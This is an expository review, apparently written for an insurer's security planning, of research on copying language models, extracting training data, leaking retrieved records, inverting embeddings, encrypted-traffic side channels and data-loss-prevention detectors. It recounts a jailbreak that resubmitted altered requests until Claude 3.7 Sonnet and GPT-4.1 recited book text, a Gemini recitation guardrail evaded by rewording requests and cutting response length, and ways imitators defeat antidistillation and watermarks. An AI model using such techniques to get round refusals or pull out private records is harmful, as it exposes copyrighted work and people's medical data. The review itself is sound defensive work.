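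The detector flagged every window made up entirely of extraction queries, and only 0.3 per cent of honest windows. It flagged 93.7 per cent of windows in which 10 per cent of the queries were extraction queries, and 59 per cent when that share was 5 per cent. PRADA, an older detector designed for attacks on image classifiers, did much worse in its original form, flagging 52 per cent of honest users and 49 per cent of attackers.

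At a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, a provider with 15 million queries a day would get about 30 false alarms from 10,000 windows of 1,500 queries each. The queries in a window might come from hundreds of customers, so someone would have to find the suspicious accounts without cutting off honest ones. The detector also needs a clean sample of past traffic. When the researchers mixed 5 per cent extraction queries into that sample, the false-alarm rate rose to 63 per cent.

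Liu, Guo and Dong also tested imitators who chose their questions to resemble honest traffic. In the most diluted windows, detection fell from 84 to 70 per cent, and the student's accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. This suggests that avoiding detection makes the student less accurate, but the wider benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues suggests that it doesn't have to. The same kind of detector caught every batch from a method that generates questions from templates and follow-ups, but none from plain imitation, which used a pool made up mostly of real people's chatbot questions. Plain imitation was also among the most accurate of the six methods.

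The benchmark's smaller batches, 50 questions instead of 1,500, probably explain some of the difference. The more important reason is that the detector measures how two mixtures of questions differ. If an imitator's mixture matches that of honest customers, no test of the questions alone can tell them apart. A narrow service such as the claims assistant is especially exposed, because a rival insurer copying it would ask about the same things as the claims handlers. The provider would have to rely on timing, payment details and the number of accounts, none of which Liu, Guo and Dong's detector uses.

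### Altering the answers

A provider can also change its answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them, though the simplest ways of doing this have little effect. Jiang had a second model paraphrase every answer, and the student scored between 63.4 and 69.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 67.8 per cent without the defence. When 30 per cent of the answers were replaced with plausible wrong ones, the student still scored 66.6 per cent, while honest users' results in mathematics fell by almost a quarter. An imitator could also check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

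Antidistillation sampling, a more sophisticated method from 2025, favours at each step the tokens that would do the most harm in training, as estimated using a small stand-in student model. In the original tests it cut students' accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's own by 20 per cent. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 questions from GSM8K, but with an imitator that tried to counter the defence. The altered answers often contained long repetitions, and deleting these before training recovered much of the students' lost accuracy without extra queries. At the three weakest settings, doubling the number of queries, with up to two further tries at each question the teacher got wrong, restored almost all of it.

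At stronger settings, honest users also have to ask again more often because more of their answers are wrong. An imitator allowed the same number of attempts as those users recovered nearly everything. The wrong answers that make the defence effective therefore also give users a legitimate reason to send the extra queries that defeat it. Where the API let the user supply the first word of the answer, starting each answer with "First" added about 5 percentage points. Anthropic removed that feature beginning with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek's API still offered it.

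Allouah and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Their student gave more weight to the answers that helped it most. Against leading defences, its accuracy was about 50 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of a student that weighted all answers equally. The student sent no extra queries, so Allouah and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what leaks. On GSM8K, generation took 2.9 times as long with the leading defence as with no defence, and 1.6 times as long with their own faster version.

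Some newer methods change the style or structure of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that a stylistic defence still degraded students after DIPPER, a paraphrasing program from 2023, had reworded the answers. A determined imitator would more likely use a capable language model, which can restructure a whole argument as well as reword its sentences. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong effect from having a model rewrite the teacher's reasoning, with no loss in the teacher's accuracy. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the same method lowered students' average accuracy by less than one percentage point under each of three extraction methods. Those students had trained on only 1,000 answers and may have had little accuracy to lose, but a provider could not count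 on the larger effect.

### Watermarks that pass into the student

A watermark helps a provider detect copying but does not prevent it. The provider uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words or patterns in its answers, and a student model trained on those answers may inherit the preference. The provider can then test a suspicious model's output for the pattern. Ma and colleagues report that their rewriting method left a watermark they could detect reliably in student models, with essentially no false alarms.

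Three other watermarks did much worse in the benchmark. One left no detectable signal in most students, and another gave its clearest signal with only one extraction method. The third, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the probability that a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance. After plain imitation, the p-value was 0.32 for a student trained on watermarked answers and 0.36 for one trained on clean answers, so the test did not distinguish between them. With the template-based method, the p-value was below one in ten million for both students, so a provider relying on the test would have falsely accused the student trained on clean answers.

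The students had trained on only 1,000 answers, and training on more might leave a stronger trace. An attacker's strongest countermeasure is to rewrite the answers before training. Translating them into French and back raised Radioactivity's p-value from 0.31 to 0.80, but lowered the student's accuracy from 58 to 49 per cent. Paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the p-value to 0.53 and lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Neither student had shown convincing evidence of the watermark even without rewriting, so these results are weak evidence of whether rewriting would remove a strong one.

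A provider can also test a suspect model without a watermark, by checking whether it gives the same answers as the original to chosen questions. The benchmark's one such test ranked the real students below unrelated models more often than above them. The highest score went to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a legitimate smaller model from the same developer as the target. Shared ancestry can apparently look like copying, so this approach risks false accusations. Both kinds of test also require output from the suspect model, which the provider can't obtain if a competitor uses its student only in-house.

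## Experiments on extracting private data

Copying a model's abilities takes thousands of answers, but a single sentence can disclose a named patient's diagnosis. Researchers have recovered passages of training text from commercial models and rebuilt short texts from their embeddings. They have also inferred the subject of encrypted conversations without decrypting them. The evidence is strongest for text that appeared many times in the training data, and for eavesdroppers who know in advance which subjects to look for. It is much weaker for a customer record that appeared only once.

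### Training text that models can repeat

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal and technical analysis, describes memorisation as a model giving unusually high probability to particular sequences from its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output such a sequence. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

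Later studies settled on a standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The test works poorly on commercial chatbots and can miss passages they have memorised, because developers train them to converse rather than to complete text.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried a longer procedure on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers used a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) that submits randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

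| Model | Altered requests before the model complied | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The scoring counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, and a novel published after the models' training produced no matches. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorise. Most of the other books yielded 10 per cent or less.

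GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated refused requests after a delay, so the model still held memorised text that it had refused to output. All four models have since been superseded, so these figures can't be applied to current ones.

### Why a famous book is weak evidence about one medical letter

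The early studies found that extraction rises with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Each repetition adjusts the weights towards the same continuation, and a larger model has more parameters for retaining detail. A famous novel that appears online in many copies and quotations is therefore more likely to be extracted than the surgeon's letter about Mrs Berg, which appears in one file.

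A model can reproduce training text even when the copies of it are not identical. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test in which TildeOpen, a model for European languages, was given the first half of each of 965 training documents and rarely reproduced the rest. One exception was a long set of medical instructions in Estonian, which it partly reproduced. The text occurred three times in the Estonian data and twice in a collection of paired translations, with further versions in other languages. Similarly, an insurer that deletes only exact duplicates from its training data could leave in a letter and three later reports that paraphrase it.

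Models can also reproduce text that is rare in their training data, so rarity does not guarantee safety. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses examples that Pythia, a family of open models, can reproduce even though they occur five times or fewer in the training data. The study selected these examples for analysis, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

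The researchers in the book experiment also knew how each book began and could check the output against a printed copy. A stranger seeking Mrs Berg's letter would have to guess its opening and could not tell a real diagnosis from an invented one.

Short texts are weak evidence of memorisation because a model can guess them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages that the open model OLMo 2 32B had trained on with similar passages written later. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but also for about 1.84 per cent of the new ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly 24 per cent of the apparent extractions therefore resulted from predictable wording. A diagnosis is often shorter than ten tokens, so a model that completes a sentence about a claimant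 with "type 2 diabetes" may only have guessed a common illness.

Cooper and colleagues propose counting a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text that was not in its training data. For Llama 3.1 70B and whole books, this threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a passage of 50 tokens. Nobody querying an API would see a passage with that probability. But a thief with the weights could calculate the probability directly and use it to test a guess about a record's contents. Stealing the insurer's fraud model therefore exposes more private data than querying it.

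### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a trained model. Let *D* be a training set that includes the record and *D*′ the same set without it. Training involves chance, so write *M*(*D*) for the model it happens to produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

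and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

When ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If a model trained without Mrs Berg's letter had a 1 in 1,000 probability of naming her clotting disorder by chance in reply to some question, training on the letter could raise that probability to at most 7.39 in 1,000, plus δ. This limit holds for any question the attacker asks, even if the attacker has the weights.

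Google's VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters, has this level of protection for all its original training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each training step, the software calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of a single example but also interferes with what the model learns. The table compares VaultGemma's test scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

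| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says VaultGemma performs on par with models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, probably because many facts appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy suppresses what a model could learn from so few. The comparison with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates the loss due to differential privacy, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

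VaultGemma's developers detected no memorisation when they ran the 50-token test on about a million samples of training text, but they detected some in every ordinary Gemma model they compared. The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. A document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. If the letter appeared three times, the exponent would become 6 and the limit in the example would rise from 0.7 to about 40 per cent. With seven copies, the inequality would give no useful limit. An insurer that wanted to protect claimants would have to group each claimant's records before training and limit their combined influence.

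### Fine-tuned models and customer records

Starting from VaultGemma would not protect the insurer's claims, because its privacy guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on. Ordinary fine-tuning could still make the model memorise the letter, because training makes several passes through the fine-tuning set and so repeats even a record that occurs in it only once.

Many fine-tuned models learn to turn a long input into a short target, such as a claim into a fraud score. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich and its hospital found that such models can expose personal details that appeared only in the inputs. Removing names from the fraud model's written reasons would therefore not be enough if the claims still contained them. The team tested invented and real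 data, and varied the language, the type of task, the size of the model and how often each detail occurred.

Redaction can also help an attacker if the model was trained on the unredacted text. The test in *CTIGuardian* (2025) assumes that the attacker has the fine-tuning documents with the sensitive details removed. The attacker prompts the model with the remaining text and checks whether it fills in the missing details. The insurer, for example, might send a redacted file to a labelling contractor but train the model on the original. An attacker with the contractor's copy could then try to recover each missing detail from the model.

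The insurer could not reliably infer its own model's leak rate from another organisation's result, because the amount a model memorises depends on its data and how long it is trained. It could measure the rate by adapting Cooper and colleagues' comparison. The data team would write 100 records for invented claimants, add one to the fine-tuning set and keep the other 99 out. Without memorisation, the chance that the trained model would give the included record a higher probability than all the others would be at most 1 per cent. Repeating the test with more planted records would show how often the model memorises one.

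Fine-tuning also removes the permissions attached to a file. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that an answer should draw only on data that everyone in the interaction has the right to see, including the data used for fine-tuning. Under that rule, an investigator who may read only motor claims could not use a model trained on medical claims. The insurer could train separate models for different groups of staff, but each model would learn from fewer claims.

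### Retrieval that returns the wrong person's file

A retrieval store keeps each document separate, so the software can check permissions for every passage. A safe design applies the check inside the database. When a handler asks about a knee operation, the database first excludes every claim the handler is not allowed to open and then searches the rest. The model never receives the excluded claims, so no wording of the question can make it reveal them.

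A simpler design retrieves whatever matches the query best and adds an instruction to the system prompt not to reveal other customers' data. Any such data retrieved is then in the model's input, and it stays private only if the model interprets the instruction correctly every time. The model could disclose it if the handler rephrases the question or if a document contains a prompt injection that contradicts the instruction.

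*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested how well language models apply access rules when they turn questions into database queries. It compared instructions in the prompt with a separate verification step and with fine-tuning on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Verification made refusals more precise, but neither it nor fine-tuning removed the trade-off. Models that leaked less data across roles also refused more legitimate requests.

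*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reviews experiments in which checks in the database were much more dependable than a filter that inferred permission from the meaning of a query. In one, row-level security, which attaches an access rule to each row of a table, reduced leakage between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero across 1,000 queries. That is weak evidence on its own, since it means a fall from about two leaks to none. The better argument for row-level security is that it excludes forbidden rows by rule, however the question is worded. The filter caught only 74.35 per cent of confidential cases when users left out the name of the project.

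The database can enforce only the permissions it has, so if a clerk labels a closed medical claim as open to all staff, the check will let all of them retrieve it. The review also reports that defences for stores organised as networks of linked records remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Permission to read a file does not settle who may receive an answer based on it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* gives the example of an email with a third person copied in, where the software should check all three people's rights before it gives the model any retrieved text. A handler who asks the assistant to draft a reply to Mrs Berg, with her employer copied in, may read her medical report, but the employer may not. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also considers it insufficient to check identity before retrieval, because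 ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain the model once it has the text. It recommends also considering the purpose of the request and the sensitivity of the content. This is sensible as an addition, but software has to guess a user's purpose, whereas it can look up the user's permissions.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

Embedding inversion attempts to reconstruct a text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. This could expose data held by operators who store only embeddings and keep the documents elsewhere, as some do on the assumption that embeddings reveal nothing. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a method in which one model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and subtracts it from the stolen one. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker repeats the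 process until the two embeddings nearly match.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied this method to two commercial embedding models and one open model, using 800 texts from each of five categories. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

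The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short sentence. A stored passage from a claims file may be 20 times as long but has an embedding of the same size, so exact recovery of whole passages is probably much rarer. But a privacy breach doesn't require an exact match. An attempt that got the diagnosis right and one other word wrong would count as a failure. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the method recovers particular sensitive details, which would be more useful to the insurer.

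Inverting embeddings requires either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, according to the comparison of attacks in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). If the vendor uses a commercial embedding model, anyone can buy that access. Inversion matters most when a thief obtains the embeddings alone, for example from a company that runs the search index. A thief who copies the vendor's whole store can usually read the passages directly, because they are stored with the embeddings.

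Adding random noise to stored embeddings makes inversion harder, but enough noise will also make the search return the wrong passages. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this without knowing the number. Suppose an embedding is (3, 4) and the secret number is 10, so the store holds (30, 40). Dividing either vector by its own length gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction the attacker needs. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists stronger protections, including encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings, but finds that they commonly reduce the speed or quality of retrieval. For most operators, it is simpler to restrict access to the embeddings as strictly as to the documents.

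### What output filters catch

Text that a model has memorised or retrieved usually reaches the user in the model's answer, so a provider can filter the answer. The filter can detect sensitive text with the same methods as a data loss prevention (DLP) tool, and it works best on long, exact copies. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a link to documentation about reciting copyrighted material.

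The researchers got around this guardrail by changing a setting and rewording the request. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they cut the maximum response length from 1,000 to 250 tokens and met no further refusals. A filter that checks each response separately may not flag a short passage, even if the user collects hundreds of passages and joins them. To catch this, the provider would have to compare the whole conversation with the protected text.

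Small changes can defeat exact matching. A filter that looks for shared runs of eight words can check 93 overlapping runs in a 100-word passage. Replacing every eighth word, 12 in all, leaves no run intact, but a reader would still recognise nearly everything. A filter can allow for some differences, but the more it allows, the more often it will block ordinary text with similar phrases.

Translation also leaves no matching runs of text, but it preserves the diagnosis. If a user asks for Mrs Berg's letter in French, her policy number will probably stay the same, so a search for it could still work unless the user also asks the model to spell out the digits. A multilingual classifier could recognise the French text as medical, but most legitimate answers from a claims assistant are medical too, and the classification would not show whether this handler may read this claim.

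Filtering private records also creates another store of data to protect, because an exact-match filter needs a copy of the insurer's records, or codes derived from them, to recognise them. A filter for a publisher's books does not have this problem because the books are already public.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without seeing any of its text. Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the characters but not how many there are, because it adds a constant amount to the length of each message. If that amount is 100 bytes, a 103-byte message contains three characters. Somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the internet provider, can record these sizes and the pauses between messages.

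In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such recordings could identify conversations about one subject, the legality of money laundering. They asked 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about it, many times each, along with 11,716 questions on other subjects. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings and tested them on wordings held back from training. Their main measure was how well a classifier finds the target conversations without raising false alarms, with 100 per cent for a perfect classifier and about 50 for a random one. The best classifier scored more than 98 per cent for 17 of the models.

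McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to traffic in which only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering. For 17 models, every alarm would be correct at a threshold that caught between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations. However, this projection can depend on a single conversation. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 conversations on other subjects, so one false alarm would correspond to about 4.3 in every 10,000. A classifier that caught half the target conversations would then be right in only 10.5 per cent of its alarms, instead of 100 per cent with no false alarms. Several of the models have a reported figure of 10.5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they extrapolated, and a much larger sample of ordinary traffic would be needed to test the projection.

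They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves timing visible |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears less smoothly |
| Inserting false messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

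Grouping tokens worked considerably better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or did not reply. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, states that random padding reduced the attack on its Azure service to a level that is no longer a practical risk. A score of 92.9 per cent can be consistent with this because the test contained nearly as many target conversations as others. When the subject is rare, even a classifier with that score can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI's *Streaming events*, part of its developer documentation, describes a padding field that the API includes by default and developers can switch off.

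Padding between the model's API and the vendor's server does not protect the connection from that server to the handler's browser. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large providers run themselves. In a test with ten medical topics, they identified the right one in 73 per cent of conversations over the GPT-4o API, which sent tokens in groups. They did so in 92 per cent of conversations with a chatbot built on a GPT model, because the chatbot's own software passed the answer on one token at a time. The insurer's claims assistant has the same arrangement.

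Zhang, Wu and colleagues then reconstructed the conversations themselves, using a language model to propose texts that fit the observed sizes. They report recovering about 70 per cent of the information on average. But they counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50 per cent similar to the original, so a successful reconstruction could still contain the wrong diagnosis. The attacker also had to collect thousands of sample conversations from the same application, which would be easier for a colleague with an account on the claims assistant than for a stranger.

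More recent work suggests that the signal is not limited to one subject. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. They identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy and which of six types of request it had received with 76.7 per cent accuracy. Each type included only ten prompts, repeated many times, so accuracy may well be lower on real users' more varied questions.

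Controls that inspect content cannot stop this leak, because the eavesdropper installs nothing on the laptop and a DLP tool would detect only an approved user sending an approved question to an approved service. *Whistledown* (2025), which presents a gateway for protecting personal details in prompts, lists traffic analysis among the attacks the gateway does not prevent. The insurer could ask its vendor to pad the messages sent to the browser, or to send each answer only when it is complete. The second option hides the individual tokens, but an eavesdropper could still observe the answer's total length and how long the model took to write it.

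## Tests of endpoint protection and data loss prevention

Published tests of data loss prevention (DLP) mostly measure one component, the detector that recognises personal data or credentials in text. The best detectors find nearly all email addresses and card numbers, but results vary widely with the language, the surrounding words and the tester's definition of sensitive data. Testers of endpoint protection run whole attacks on a simulated company network, and the leading products stop nearly all of them early. None of the tests described here includes a file of model weights or a series of extraction queries, so they provide little direct evidence about model theft.

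Recall and precision recur in the DLP tests. Recall is the share of sensitive items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A detector that flagged every prompt would have perfect recall but very poor precision.

### Card numbers, keys and other data with a fixed form

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared four detectors of personal data. Both work for Cisco, which makes network and security products, including one of the four detectors. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one type of data. They then measured recall, as a percentage, on two collections of invented text.

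| Type of data | Collection | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | AI4Privacy | 99.9 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Phone number | AI4Privacy | 90.4 | 80.8 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| Card number | AI4Privacy | 97.6 | 68.5 | 56.8 | Not compared |
| Card number | Nemotron-PII | 99.7 | 99.7 | 97.5 | Not compared |
| Tax number | AI4Privacy | 85.4 | 63.7 | 39.5 | Not compared |
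| Tax number | Nemotron-PII | 96.9 | 92.9 | 84.7 | Not compared |

Fastino's detector found almost every card number in Nemotron-PII but little more than half of those in AI4Privacy, which covers eight languages and often gives few clues about what a number is. NVIDIA trained its detector on another part of Nemotron-PII, which probably helped it on that collection. Language made a large difference even to the best detector. Of the card, social security and tax numbers combined, Cisco's detector found 100 per cent in English and 65 per cent in Hindi, while NVIDIA's found 66 per cent in English and 41 per cent in Hindi.

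The definition of a correct answer mattered even more. AI4Privacy's original labels count some strings as passport or social security numbers although nothing in the sentence indicates what they are. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the text under stricter written rules, and the table uses the new labels. Under the original labels, the recall of Cisco's detector for social security numbers falls from 92.3 to 23.7 per cent, although its output is the same. The answers of two other language models matched the new labels in about 70 per cent of a sample of disputed cases, so the rules seem mostly reasonable. But Cisco trained its detector on those rules and also used them to count every detector's false alarms, which probably favoured its own product. An insurer can't compare recall figures from two vendors unless both used the same labels.

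Older tools rely more on patterns and tend to raise more false alarms. Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns with a model that recognises names. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found 75 to 78 per cent of the personal details in tutoring transcripts, but only about a quarter of its alerts were correct because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Several large language models found a similar share of the details, and a far higher proportion of their alerts were correct. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a test by the developers of a rival tool, found that 51 per cent of Presidio's alerts for dates of birth were correct, since it flagged dates of every kind. A claims file is full of treatment dates and would probably cause the same problem.

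Trained classifiers can make this mistake too. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 100 invented samples, in which the filter had a precision of 62 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent. Dates caused 44.5 per cent of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest source of misses.

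For secrets such as API keys, a language model can usefully check what a pattern matcher finds. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 3,000 strings that patterns had picked out of source code. The model scored 0.985 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Patterns alone would have had a precision of 50 per cent on these strings, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of real and false secrets. The test also can't measure how many secrets the patterns missed.

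Credentials in working software are less regular in form. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners on 194 credentials from production web applications. Many were encoded or encrypted, and only six were Google API keys, which have a recognisable form. Identifying the secrets was also uncertain. One language model extracted 247 candidates, and a second agreed on 207 of them. *SecretSifter* (2026), whose author built the scanner under test, acknowledges that the scanner's design drew on prior knowledge of the credentials in the organisation that supplied the data. The scanner's recall may well be lower elsewhere, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the credentials are real.

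### Diagnoses, plans and other data that is sensitive by meaning

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors can also recognise information such as a diagnosis. It used invented records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal information. The most sensitive group of data includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, and none of the five detectors they compared was ServiceNow's.

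| Detector | Method | F1, all data | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a name recogniser | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Small trained model | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained classifier | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.636 | 77% |

The language models' advantage was largest for incomplete identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent of these, compared with 2 per cent for Presidio. Both language models are now some way behind the newest ones, which may do better.

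These figures may be too favourable for real claims. Vats and colleagues note that generated text tends to express health and religion in distinctive words, which makes them easier to find. Privacy Filter's 57 per cent also came largely from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and it performed poorly on categories such as religion. People also found sensitivity hard to judge. Two human checkers agreed on the sensitivity level of 90.5 per cent of items, but this was only modestly better than chance because most items had the same level.

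The test does not cover free paraphrase or business secrets. A handler might write that "the teacher with the new knee bleeds far too easily", which colleagues could connect to Mrs Berg although it contains no name, number or medical term. The sentence "We stop paying for knee operations in March" contains no personal data, but it could move an insurer's share price. *SafeGPT* (2026) proposes comparing prompts with a network of facts drawn from a company's internal documents. Such a tool might recognise the insurer's plan if someone had indexed a document about it.

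If the detector is a large language model hosted by another company, the check sends the data outside the organization. The payments company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) avoids this by running pattern rules and a trained detector inside its own network before any prompt goes to a model vendor. The detector also has to be fast, because it reads every prompt. On one GPU, Cisco's small model handled about 60 inputs a second and Privacy Filter about six.

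An organisation may benefit more from training a small detector on its own text than from buying a larger one. Hsu and Berlin cite *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 benchmarks. In it, an older type of model outperformed Privacy Filter after training on only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the field.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Most of a detector's alerts can be wrong when sensitive prompts are rare, even if it has good recall and a low false-alarm rate. Suppose an organisation's staff send one million prompts, of which 0.5 per cent, or 5,000, are sensitive. A detector with 90 per cent recall finds 4,500 of them and misses 500. If it also flags 2 per cent of the 995,000 harmless prompts, it raises 19,900 false alarms. About 18 per cent of its 24,400 alerts are correct.

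The table keeps the same prompts and the same recall but changes the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,900 | 18% |
| 1.2% | 11,940 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 82% |

Hsu and Berlin's limit of 0.1 per cent applied to each type of data separately. A detector that looks for twelve types, each at that limit, could flag up to 1.2 per cent of harmless prompts if the false alarms never coincided. The organisation would then be in the middle row rather than the last.

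If the tool in the first row blocked every flagged prompt, staff would lose answers they needed, and some would probably use unmonitored personal phones instead. A warning takes a few seconds and lets staff decide whether to send the prompt, but it prevents a disclosure only if they heed it. If they heeded two-thirds of the correct warnings, the organisation would prevent 3,000 disclosures, and the other 2,000 sensitive prompts would still be sent. Frequent false warnings would probably make staff heed a smaller share of the correct ones.

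A second check can make blocking more practical. Hsu and Berlin suggest running a lightweight detector on all traffic and a more resource-intensive one on the traffic it flags. In the illustration, if the second detector confirmed 95 per cent of the correct alerts and rejected 90 per cent of the false ones, 4,275 correct alerts and 1,990 false ones would be left. About 68 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct.

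The choice can also differ by type of data. The insurer could block policy numbers that match its own records, since such matches should rarely be false alarms, and only warn about text that seems medical. The payments company sets a separate policy for each use, based partly on how many false alarms are acceptable for that use.

### Warnings and redaction

Warnings seem best suited to honest mistakes. Many participants in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study in critical infrastructure, described employees who did not know which information was sensitive or which AI tools their employer allowed. A warning that explains both could help these employees. Participants also described staff uploading internal material to public AI tools, and said that monitoring or DLP had generally detected these incidents. This is weak evidence that DLP catches most uploads, because participants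 couldn't report incidents that nobody had noticed.

Redaction removes the sensitive words and sends the rest of the prompt. Some tools instead substitute invented values and restore the real ones in the answer. SurrogateShield's developers tested this method on their own data and report that none of the personal details they had identified in 1,124 queries reached the model. But substitution can change the question. If a handler asks whether a claimant is old enough for a benefit, an invented date of birth may produce the wrong answer. *PII-Bench* (2025) therefore tests whether a system can tell which details a query needs and mask only the others.

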